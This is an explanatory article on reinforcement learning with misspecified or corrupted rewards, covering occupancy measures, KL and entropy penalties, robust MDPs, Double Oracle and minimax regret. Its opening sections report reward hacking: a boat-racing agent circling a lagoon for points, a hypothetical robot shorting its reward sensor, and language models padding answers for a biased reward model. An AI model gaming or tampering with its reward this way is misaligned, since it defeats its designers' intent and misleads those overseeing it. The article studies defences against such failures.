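# Robustness to adversarial and misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning, and what regularisation contributes

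## Rewards, policies and the ways a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward over time as it can. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train language models. The reward is meant to represent something the designer wants, such as a clean house or a helpful answer, but it often does so badly. The designer may write the wrong formula or estimate the reward from too little data, or somebody may tamper with the signal before it reaches the agent.

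There are two main ways to protect an agent against such errors. In robust optimisation, the designer specifies a set of possible true rewards, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them. In regularisation, the designer subtracts a penalty on the agent's behaviour from the original reward. Engineers mostly adopted these penalties for other reasons, but the resulting behaviour is also robust to some changes in the reward. The two approaches share a lot of mathematics, but one cannot always replace the other.

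### Policies and the time they spend

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s, a), a distribution ν₀ over starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as one now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return:

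J(π) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor (1 − γ) turns the discounted sum into an average per step, so a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

Take a robot that starts in a hallway. It can wait there for a reward of 0.3, or go to the kitchen for a reward of 0. Once in the kitchen it stays and works, earning 1.2 per step. Let γ be 0.5, which is far lower than anyone would use but keeps the arithmetic short, and let the robot toss a fair coin at each step in the hallway. The chance that it is still there after t steps is (1/2)ᵗ, so its discounted share of time in the hallway is 0.5 × Σₜ (0.5 × 0.5)ᵗ = 2/3. The coin splits this evenly between waiting and going, and the kitchen takes the remaining third. These shares, 1/3 for each state-action pair, make up the policy's occupancy measure:

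μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Weighting each reward by its share gives the return, (0.3 + 0 + 1.2)/3 = 0.5.

The same thing works in every MDP with bounded rewards, and Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, prove it in a few lines. Since γ is below 1 the sum converges, and the expectation can move inside it. The expected reward at step t is then a sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a). Swapping the two sums leaves each r(s, a) multiplied by (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which is its occupancy. So

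J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) = ⟨μ, r⟩

which is an inner product between two lists of numbers. (Conventions differ here. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, drop the factor 1 − γ, so their occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ).)

The inner product keeps the policy and the reward apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a two-step calculation: a step from policy to occupancy in which the reward plays no part, then a linear step. If the true reward is r' = r − Δr, the policy's return becomes

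⟨μ, r − Δr⟩ = ⟨μ, r⟩ − ⟨μ, Δr⟩

and an error costs its size times the share of time the policy spends where the error sits. Suppose kitchen work is really worth 0.3 and not 1.2. The coin-tossing robot loses 0.3. A robot that goes to the kitchen at once spends half its discounted time working there, and loses 0.45. A robot that always waits loses nothing. Under the nominal reward, meaning the one the agent receives, going at once returned 0.6, tossing the coin 0.5 and waiting 0.3. Under the true reward the figures are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, and the ranking has turned upside down.

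Not every list of shares belongs to some policy. The total share of each state must equal what the starting distribution puts there plus the discounted flow from other pairs:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s', a') μ(s', a')

For the hallway, this is 2/3 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3. Because these flow constraints are linear, the achievable occupancies form a convex polytope, and finding the best policy becomes a linear programme over it. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total share of state s recovers the policy, so one can work with occupancies throughout and convert back to policies at the end.

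### Where reward errors come from

The simplest case is a wrong reward that is fixed and noise-free. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells a well-known example in which an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The game's score was the proxy reward, the one used in training. The true reward, which measures what the designer wants, would have depended on finishing the race. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such proxies by type of error. A traffic controller's proxy may include the right measures, such as commute time and acceleration, but weight them wrongly. It may also use a different measure for the same concept, or cover only part of the domain. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scoring rules from bugs in the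 environment because they need different repairs, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

Developers often estimate the reward from data instead of specifying it by hand. For language models, they commonly fit a reward model to human judgements of which answer is better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer and s is a spurious feature that happened to correlate with approval in the data. Length is a familiar example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model links verbosity with quality. With α = 0.8, a long answer with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.6, while a terse one with q = 0.55 and s = 0 scores 0.44, so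 the worse answer gets the higher reward. The data do, however, carry some information about the likely size of the estimation error.

A correct reward can also be corrupted before the agent observes it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. They model this with a corruption function that maps the true reward in each state to an observed one. The observed reward is biased, so the error does not average out over many observations as ordinary noise does. Their corruption function stays fixed, so it also covers the boat race. Work on learning algorithms usually allows the corruption to occur at particular moments of training. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025), an adversary controls a small fraction ε of the rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous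 Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies corrupted rewards in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The agent may also cause the corruption itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "tampering" only for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and excludes the gaming of a badly written reward function.

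A reward can change over time without being wrong. A shop's customers may want different things each week, even though each week's sales figures are accurate. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies both change and corruption in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks an action and observes only that action's reward. An adversary picks a new reward vector θₜ in each round, then sees the agent's action and adds a corruption cₜ to the observation, within a total budget C. The corruption cannot be treated as part of θₜ, because cₜ depends on the action the agent drew, and because Di and Gu evaluate the agent on the clean rewards and not on what it observed.

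A worst-case objective takes a set U of rewards that might be true (an uncertainty set) and solves

max over π of min over r' in U of ⟨μ, r'⟩

where μ is the occupancy of π. The agent commits to a policy, and one unknown reward function then decides its return. This describes a mistaken formula and an estimate with error. It does not describe learning from corrupted observations, where the difficulty lies in forming an estimate in the first place, though a designer could apply it afterwards to whatever estimate the learner ends up with. Nor does it describe a reward that keeps changing while the agent adapts.

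Even for a fixed mistake, what an agent can guarantee depends on the choice of U. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which rules nothing out cannot guarantee good performance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every true reward R there is a mirror image 1 − R which, with a suitably altered corruption, produces the same observations. Over t steps a policy's totals in the two worlds add up to t, so a high total in one means a low total in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret, its shortfall against the best policy in hindsight, is therefore at least half that of the worst policy possible. The fractions and budgets in the later papers rule out some of the possible corruptions. Assuming that the true reward lies within some small ε of the observed one everywhere is not safe either. Everitt and colleagues point out that all their examples violate this assumption. In the lagoon,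 for instance, the observed reward is high and the true reward is about zero. A small uniform set around the nominal reward is much better suited to an estimate backed by plenty of data than to the boat race.

### Entropy and KL penalties

Regularisation starts from a different worry, namely that plain reward maximisation makes policies too extreme. An MDP with an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state with certainty. As Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, note, an entropy term can make the optimal policy random. The entropy of a policy in state s is

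H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With two actions it is 0.693 for an even split, 0.325 for a 90/10 split and 0 for certainty (using natural logarithms). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures departure from a chosen reference policy π₀ instead:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n minus the entropy, so for the 90/10 split it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Penalising divergence from a uniform π₀ therefore favours the same policies as rewarding entropy, which is why *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as the case of a uniform reference.

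In the notation of Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, the agent then maximises

⟨μ, r⟩ − (1/β) Σₛ μ(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s))

where μ(s) is the total share of state s. A small β means a heavy penalty, and as β grows the ordinary problem returns. Papers on language models tend to write β for the weight itself, which reverses the meaning of "large β".

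The usual reasons for the penalty are exploration and stability. An agent that settles early on one action stops learning about the others. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) built a widely used control algorithm on the entropy objective in *Soft Actor-Critic*, and reported wider exploration and very similar performance across random seeds. They also mention robustness to model and estimation errors, but take that claim from earlier work.

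An entropy bonus can also help in ways other than exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) ran gradient ascent on a 5 × 5 grid with a better and a worse reward in two corners. They computed the gradient exactly, to rule out lack of samples as a cause of failure. About 25% of random starting points still led to an inferior policy, but none did with an entropy bonus that faded during training. The bonus had changed the objective, creating uphill directions where it had been flat. In their robot-control simulations, the benefit varied with the environment. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the theory behind part of this. Entropy adds curvature and makes the optimal policy unique, though it does not in general make the objective concave.

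The evidence for language models is more divided. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty weight of only 0.0001, and found that the penalty stabilised long runs and kept the model's outputs from narrowing too early. They also credit it with reducing overfitting to spurious reward signals. But they had to replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model from time to time, because otherwise the penalty came to dominate and progress slowed. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that did better with no KL term, and *ARMOR* (2026) finds that the penalty stabilises training only by keeping the policy so close to its reference that it cannot explore. Part of the problem is that KL(π‖π₀) penalises a policy only lightly for dropping actions. If the reference policy gives two actions equal probability and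 the trained policy drops one, the divergence is only log 2. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models without prior supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs had already learned to reason coherently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also shows that some common ways of estimating the divergence bias the gradient and can make training collapse. Stability is therefore a fair reason to use a KL penalty in some set-ups and a poor one in others, and in neither case does it guarantee protection against wrong rewards.

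### Support functions and convex conjugates

Two definitions from convex analysis connect penalties with sets of rewards. The support function of a set Z, at a vector y, is the largest inner product between y and any member of Z:

σ_Z(y) = max over z in Z of ⟨z, y⟩

Suppose a policy plays two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the nominal rewards may be too high by up to 0.3 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. The policy's expected reward can then fall below its nominal value by at most 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, which is the support function of this set of errors at (0.6, 0.4).

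The convex conjugate does something similar for a function Ω:

Ω*(y) = max over x of ⟨x, y⟩ − Ω(x)

If Ω(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²) and y = (3, 1), the best choice is x = (3, 1), and the conjugate is 10 − 5 = 5. Applying the operation twice gives back the original function, provided that Ω is convex and meets a mild continuity condition:

Ω(x) = max over y of ⟨x, y⟩ − Ω*(y)

A convex penalty is thus a maximum over linear functions. When x is an occupancy measure, y plays the same role as Δr in ⟨μ, Δr⟩, so we can interpret the penalty as an adversary that changes the reward.

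For the KL divergence from a reference π₀, Nachum and Dai give the conjugate as log Σₐ π₀(a) exp y(a). If π₀ is uniform over two actions and y = (1, 0), this equals 0.62, which is between the average of the two entries of y (0.5) and their maximum (1). This formula assumes that x is a probability distribution. Brekelmans and colleagues allow x to be any non-negative vector and add correction terms to the divergence. Their conjugate is Σₐ π₀(a) exp y(a) − 1, which equals 0.86 for the same π₀ and y. Both versions are in use, so it helps to check which one a result relies on.

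Derman and colleagues use the characteristic function of a set, which is 0 inside the set and infinite outside it. The conjugate of this function is the set's support function, so a hard limit on the possible errors and a graded cost on them are in this sense two cases of the same construction.

Brekelmans and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. It has one state and two actions, with nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. If p is the probability of taking the first action, the occupancy measure is the policy itself, (p, 1 − p), and the return is 1.1p + 0.8(1 − p). An agent that maximises this return always takes the first action. But the first action's nominal reward is only 0.3 higher, so this choice would be wrong if the nominal rewards overstated the difference by more than 0.3.

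## Robust Markov decision processes with an uncertain reward

Suppose that each of these two rewards may be too high by up to 0.5, whatever the error in the other. In the worst case, the first action is worth 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 and the second 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An agent that takes the first action with probability p has a worst-case expected reward of 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1. The best policy is therefore still deterministic and always takes the first action. The worst case lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.3. The second action would be better if, for example, only the first reward were 0.5 too high, since the rewards would then be 0.6 and 0.8.

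Now suppose that the two errors share a budget and add up to at most 0.5. The worst case puts the whole 0.5 on whichever action the agent takes more often, so the agent can count on

1.1p + 0.8(1 − p) − 0.5 max(p, 1 − p)

At p = 1 this is 0.6, as before. At p = 1/2 it reaches its maximum, 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, so the agent should choose between the two actions with equal probability. The best policy is now further from the nominal one than before, even though fewer rewards are possible.

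Both calculations maximise the return under the worst reward in a set U, each with a different U. An MDP with known transitions and this objective is called a reward-robust MDP. How the reward errors in U depend on one another determines the form of the best policy and how hard it is to find.

### Why the early work concerned transitions

Researchers first studied worst cases over transition probabilities. Iyengar (2002) recounts in *Robust dynamic programming* that Satia and Lave in 1973 and White and Eldeib in 1994 confined the transition matrix to a given polytope. Satia and Lave evaluated a policy by alternating between computing its values and finding the worst transitions for those values, but they did not show that the procedure converges. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) found in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* that the general problem is NP-hard but becomes tractable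 when the set of models is convex.

Iyengar objected that none of this work had discussed an independence condition that the standard methods need. He called it rectangularity, a name he took from economics. It requires that the adversary's choice in one state-action pair at one time never limits its choices elsewhere or later. Under this condition, the usual tools of dynamic programming, which compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, have robust counterparts. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui derived a similar recursion that replaces the expected future cost with the support function of the set of possible transition probabilities. They built those sets from data using the KL divergence and showed that, for a problem of N steps and an accuracy of ε, robustness increases the computation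 only by a factor of about log(N/ε). Both lines of work appeared in journals in 2005.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that solving robust Markov decision processes with general uncertainty sets is NP-hard. According to *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023), most work since then has assumed that the uncertainty is independent between states, and most has kept the reward fixed. Gadot and colleagues think transitions have received more attention because they are harder to handle, since a small error in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others.

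There are two more mundane reasons for the emphasis on uncertain transitions. First, if the adversary chooses each reward separately, an uncertain reward requires no new theory, because the designer can subtract the largest possible error from every reward and solve an ordinary MDP. Second, Iyengar remarks that one can treat the reward as certain without loss of generality. His rewards may depend on the next state, so a designer can split that state into a copy with a high reward and a copy with a low one, and leave the probability of reaching each copy uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) still develops the theory for uncertain transitions and covers uncertain rewards in a later chapter on related models.

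### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman update

A set of rewards is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the reward of each state-action pair from that pair's own set, regardless of its other choices. It is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses a vector of rewards for each state, one entry per action, from that state's own set Uₛ. Errors in the rewards of different actions in the same state may then share a budget, as in the coin-tossing example above, but errors in different states may not. In a coupled set, the rewards the adversary can choose in one state may also depend on its choices in other states.

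With an s-rectangular set, the agent can find its best policy through the robust Bellman update. The calculation begins with a guess v(s) at the value of each state, meaning the discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards, without the factor 1 − γ. It then replaces every guess by

v(s) ← max over π(·|s) of min over r' in Uₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r'(a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) v(s') ]

The expression in brackets is the reward of an action plus the discounted value of the next state. The minimum gives the value under the worst rewards for a given mixture of actions in this state, and the maximum is taken over mixtures to get the best worst case. Derman and colleagues note that the update is a contraction, so each pass multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ and the guesses converge to the true robust values.

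If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, each action has its own worst reward whatever the agent's mixture, and the update simplifies to

v(s) ← max over a of [ min r'(s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) v(s') ]

The robot in the hallway earns 0.3 for waiting, 0 for going and 1.2 for kitchen work, with γ = 0.5. Suppose the reward for waiting may be too high by up to 0.05 and the reward for kitchen work by up to 0.9, while the reward for going is certain. The worst rewards are then 0.25 for waiting, 0 for going and 0.3 for kitchen work. Starting from v = 0, the first pass gives the kitchen a value of 0.3 and the hallway 0.25, from waiting. On the second pass, the kitchen rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. In the hallway, waiting gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 and going gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The values converge to 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the hallway, where going would give only 0.3. So the robot waits,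 although under the nominal reward it would go at once. Multiplying the hallway's value by 1 − γ gives a guaranteed return of 0.25 per step.

In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the agent never gains by randomising, because a mixture only averages the best worst-case action with worse ones. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary must divide a total error among the actions before the agent draws one. It can put all of that error on a single action if the agent is predictable, so randomising forces it either to spread the error across several actions or to put some on actions the agent may not draw.

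Optimising over mixtures makes each update slower, but still practical. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives exact algorithms for both kinds of rectangular set when the limit is on the sum of absolute errors, and their running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) develops a unified framework for a broad class of robust MDPs.

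The update in principle lets the adversary choose again on every visit to a state, whereas a mistaken reward formula stays the same. Iyengar proves that for rectangular sets this difference does not change the value of a stationary policy, one that uses the same action probabilities whenever it returns to a state. The adversary's best reply to such a policy is also the same on every visit.

### Why uncertain rewards are easier than uncertain transitions

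The independence condition is nearly essential for uncertain transitions. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) concludes that only s-rectangular models of uncertain transitions are tractable in full generality. Uncertain rewards do not require the condition. Gadot and colleagues prove that, for any convex and compact set of rewards, coupled or not, some stationary policy is optimal and the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter.

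Both follow from the form of the return, ⟨μ, r'⟩. A policy that depends on the full history still has an occupancy measure that satisfies the same flow constraints as that of a stationary policy. Dividing this measure by its total for each state therefore gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy and the same return under every reward in U, so the agent gains nothing from memory.

For the exchange, the occupancies form a compact convex set, U is another, and the inner product is linear in each. The minimax theorem then gives

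max over μ of min over r' of ⟨μ, r'⟩ = min over r' of max over μ of ⟨μ, r'⟩

so the agent loses nothing by committing first. The argument has to run through occupancies, because the return is not in general a concave function of the policy's action probabilities.

The hallway robot illustrates both results. Suppose the rewards for waiting and for kitchen work are too high by at most 0.9 in total, divided between them in any way. The adversary then subtracts the full 0.9 from the reward for whichever activity takes up more of the robot's time. The table compares this adversary with one that may subtract 0.9 from each reward.

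| Policy | Share waiting | Share working | Nominal return | Worst return, shared 0.9 | Worst return, 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Toss a coin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Go at once | 0 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the shared budget, tossing a coin beats both deterministic policies, and the exchange shows that no policy does better. If the adversary takes 0.1 from waiting and 0.8 from work, the rewards become 0.2 and 0.4. In this MDP the share of time spent waiting plus twice the share spent working is always 1, so every policy then returns exactly 0.2. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 0.2, and tossing a coin guarantees that much. Knowing this worst reward is not enough to find the robust policy, because all policies do equally well against it, including always waiting, which could return −0.6 under a different reward.

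When the transitions are uncertain, the adversary's choice changes the occupancies. The return is then no longer an inner product of one vector the agent picks and another the adversary picks, so the argument above no longer holds. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) compares uncertain transitions with uncertain rewards under the same kind of coupled set, in which the parameters of at most D states differ from their nominal values. If the deviations may affect transitions, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's parameters can only vary along a line segment. If they affect only rewards, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, provided that it is easy to minimise a linear function over each state's set. This is because, once the occupancy is fixed, one can compute the greatest possible loss in each state separately and add up the D largest.

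Mannor and colleagues also had a statistical reason for the limit D. If each state's parameters have a small, independent probability of being wrong, they are very unlikely to all be wrong together. With 100 states and a 5% chance of error in each, their bound implies that with 95% probability at most 11 states deviate. Statistical independence between errors is thus an argument against rectangular sets, which let the adversary choose each state's parameters independently and so make every state deviate at once.

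If the possible rewards form a polytope with corners r¹, …, rᴷ, the robust problem is a linear programme. The agent chooses an occupancy μ and a number z to

maximise z, subject to z ≤ ⟨μ, rᵏ⟩ for every k, the flow constraints, and μ ≥ 0

The worst reward for any μ lies at a corner, so z ends up equal to the guaranteed return. In the hallway example, the corners are the nominal reward, the reward with 0.9 subtracted from waiting, and the reward with 0.9 subtracted from work. The solution puts a share of 1/3 on each state-action pair, which is the coin-toss policy.

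A polytope can have far too many corners to list. If 100 rewards can each vary within an interval, there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners but only 200 inequalities. Writing the limits on the error as CΔr ≤ d, one can replace the worst case by its linear-programming dual and

maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ − ⟨d, λ⟩, subject to Cᵀλ = μ, λ ≥ 0 and the flow constraints

This version replaces the adversary with a term subtracted from the nominal return, much like a penalty. Iyengar found that the natural linear-programming analogue for uncertain transitions is not convex.

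All of this assumes that the agent may randomise. If it must use a deterministic policy, the problem is NP-hard even with only two periods and at most one terminal reward that can deviate. A hospital that wants a deterministic treatment rule, for instance, cannot rely on the linear programme to produce one.

### Costs chosen by an adversary

Two decades before Gadot and colleagues, McMahan, Gordon and Blum solved the problem for a finite list of possible cost functions in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). Their robot had to cross a building without knowing where an opponent had put a surveillance sensor. Each allowed placement gives a different cost for being in each part of the building, so not knowing the placement is equivalent to not knowing the reward function. They also suggest a use without an opponent, in which three judges rate a welding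 robot, one by speed, one by power consumption and one by precision, and any of them can eliminate it. The designer then wants the policy that maximises the lowest of the three scores.

McMahan and colleagues treat the problem as a matrix game. The rows are the robot's deterministic policies, the columns are the opponent's cost functions, and each player may randomise. A random choice among policies has the same occupancy as some stationary policy, so solving the game solves the robust MDP. The linear programme above solves it, with costs in place of rewards. But the programme has a variable for every state-action pair, and a general-purpose solver does not exploit how easy it is to plan for a single known cost function.

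Their Double Oracle algorithm makes use of that fact. It keeps a short list of policies and a short list of cost functions, and repeats the following steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both players are restricted to their lists, which gives a mixture for each.
2. Find the best policy against the opponent's mixture, by ordinary planning against the average cost, and add it to the robot's list.
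3. Find the worst cost function for the robot's mixture, and add it to the opponent's list.
4. Stop when neither list grows.

Steps 2 and 3 also give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the full game, so one can stop early with a known error.

Suppose the game in the hallway example starts with one policy, going at once, and one reward, the nominal one. The adversary's best reply to going at once is to take 0.9 from kitchen work, which cuts the return to 0.15. The robot's best reply to that reward is to wait, which returns 0.3. The adversary then adds the reward that takes 0.9 from waiting. In the resulting game the robot goes at once with probability 2/3 and waits for ever with probability 1/3, which guarantees an expected return of 0.2. Neither side can do better by adding another policy or reward. The robot now randomises only once, at the start, but its expected time is divided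 in thirds exactly as if it tossed a coin at each step. The adversary takes 0.9 from kitchen work with probability 8/9 and from waiting with probability 1/9, and the average is the reward found earlier, 0.2 for waiting and 0.4 for work.

The method saves time when only a few policies and cost functions matter. On a map with 32 possible placements, the opponent's best strategy put nearly all its weight on four of them. With a grid of 54 × 45 cells and 32 placements, the linear programme took 56.8 seconds on a computer of the time and Double Oracle took 1.9. With 135 × 113 cells and 92 placements, the times were 8,713 and 18.3 seconds, and Double Oracle needed only 30 rounds. McMahan and colleagues attribute part of the second gap to a shortage of memory for the linear programme, which did not affect the smaller problem.

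They call it their most limiting assumption that the robot never observes the costs it incurs during a run. If it could, it might check whether a corridor is under watch before entering, and a policy with memory would then be better than a stationary one. The problem would become a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must infer a hidden state from its observations, and these are much harder to solve. The result of Gadot and colleagues on stationary policies has the same limit, since the histories in their proof contain states and actions but no rewards. A reward-robust policy therefore suits an agent that has finished learning, or one whose observed rewards carry no information about the true ones.

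### Over-caution from rectangular sets

The robust Bellman update is simple and fast, and it also converges on a coupled set, but Gadot and colleagues prove that the resulting values are those of the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the coupled one. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had proved the counterpart for transitions. When the update minimises over rewards in a state s, it considers every vector of rewards that the set allows in s and ignores what the same reward function does elsewhere. The coupled set and its rectangular enclosure allow the same vectors in each state, so every update is identical for the two sets, and so is the limit.

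In effect, the adversary can use the full budget again in every state. For the hallway robot with a shared budget of 0.9, the enclosure is the set in the last column of the table, where waiting and working can each lose 0.9. The update values the coin toss at −0.1, although it actually guarantees 0.2, and selects going at once, which guarantees 0.15. The robot loses a quarter of its guaranteed return by guarding against a combination of errors that the designer has ruled out.

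The excess grows with the number of states. If the square root of the summed squared errors is limited to α, the enclosure still allows an error of size α in every state at once. By the same measure, those errors total α√S for S states, which is ten times the intended limit when there are 100 states. Gadot and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might become too cautious to approach its destination if trained against such a set.

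An experiment in a small, randomly generated MDP compared two robust policies. The agent knew the transitions and the nominal reward, but not the Gaussian distribution with correlated errors that generated the test rewards. One policy guarded against an error of size α in each state separately (a rectangular set), and the other against a total error of size α (a coupled set). Over 1,000 test rewards, the policy with the total limit did better in the worst 5% of cases, and its results depended less on the choice of α. The comparison somewhat favours the coupled set, because the rectangular set is much larger at the same α and a designer could choose a smaller α for it. But the designer would then have to tune many local limits to imitate one global limit, and no product of separate sets can make a large error in one state reduce the error allowed in another.

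Mannor and colleagues keep both the budget and dynamic programming by adding to the state a counter of how many deviations the adversary has left, then computing a value for each combination of state and counter. This works even when transitions are uncertain. However, it changes the problem, because the budget now limits the number of time steps at which deviations occur, and the adversary can react to the state the agent has reached. The agent must also notice each deviation to keep count. This is possible in one of their examples, where a helicopter pilot can see a storm, but an agent with a mistaken reward function usually gets no such signal.

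## Guarding against regret, bad percentiles and uncertain beliefs

A coupled set stops the adversary from choosing combinations of errors that the designer has ruled out, but the agent still judges each policy only by the reward function in the set under which that policy does worst. It can therefore give up a lot of reward for very little protection. Suppose one action always earns 0.61 and another earns somewhere between 0.6 and 1.6. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward takes the first action, which avoids a possible loss of 0.01 but may forgo a gain of up to 0.99.

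In 2006, Xu and Mannor proposed weighing the worst case against the nominal return. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method uses parametric linear programming to compute every policy that no other policy beats on both counts, so the designer can see how much nominal return must be given up for a better worst case. Later proposals dropped the worst-case return. Some compare each policy with the best one available under the same reward, and others use probabilities, so that an unlikely reward counts for less than a likely one.

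### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy under a reward r' is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for r'. If V*(r') is the highest return any policy can achieve under r', then

Regret(μ, r') = V*(r') − ⟨μ, r'⟩

A minimax-regret policy minimises the largest regret over the set U. If the true reward is in U, no other policy would have done better by more than the minimax value. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this criterion to MDPs with reward functions that a user has only partly specified.

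In the earlier example, the two actions have nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Suppose each reward could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, so the first lies in [0.6, 1.6] and the second in [0.3, 1.3]. The agent takes the first action with probability p. If the first action is better, the agent loses at most (1 − p)(1.6 − 0.3) = 1.3(1 − p). If the second is better, it loses at most p(1.3 − 0.6) = 0.7p. The worst regret is smallest where these two bounds are equal, at p = 0.65. It is 0.455 there, compared with 0.7 if the agent always takes the first action.

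The max-min policy still always takes the first action and guarantees a reward of 0.6, whereas the minimax-regret policy guarantees only 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.495. Minimax regret suits a designer who wants to avoid missing a much better policy, but is a poor choice for one who needs to keep the reward above some floor. In the example with the guaranteed reward of 0.61, it takes the uncertain action 99% of the time.

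Minimax regret is itself a max-min problem with altered rewards. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every entry of r' lowers every policy's return by that constant. Taking the constant to be V*(r') gives

min over μ of max over r' of [ V*(r') − ⟨μ, r'⟩ ] = − max over μ of min over r' of ⟨μ, r' − V*(r')⟩

In other words, the designer lowers each reward function by its own optimal value and then solves for the best worst case. In the example, the rewards (1.6, 0.3) become (0, −1.3) and the rewards (0.6, 1.3) become (−0.7, 0). At p = 0.65 the agent gets −0.455 under both. The original set was rectangular, but the lowered rewards form a coupled set because V*(r') depends on all the rewards at once. The agent therefore now gains by randomising.

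If U has a short list of corners r¹, …, rᴷ, the problem remains a linear programme. One computes V*(rᵏ) for each corner and replaces the earlier constraints with z ≤ ⟨μ, rᵏ⟩ − V*(rᵏ). If there are too many corners to list, the problem becomes much harder than the max-min problem, where the adversary minimises a linear function of r', which is easy over a polytope. To maximise regret, the adversary must maximise V*(r') − ⟨μ, r'⟩, which is convex in r' because V* is a maximum of linear functions. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, but there may be no quick way to find which one. Xu and Mannor, who called this parametric regret, proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

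Regan and Boutilier's exact method resembles Double Oracle, except that the adversary adds the reward under which the current policy has the greatest regret. Finding that reward requires a binary variable for every state-action pair, so the method is practical only for small MDPs. Letting those variables take fractional values made the method far faster, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

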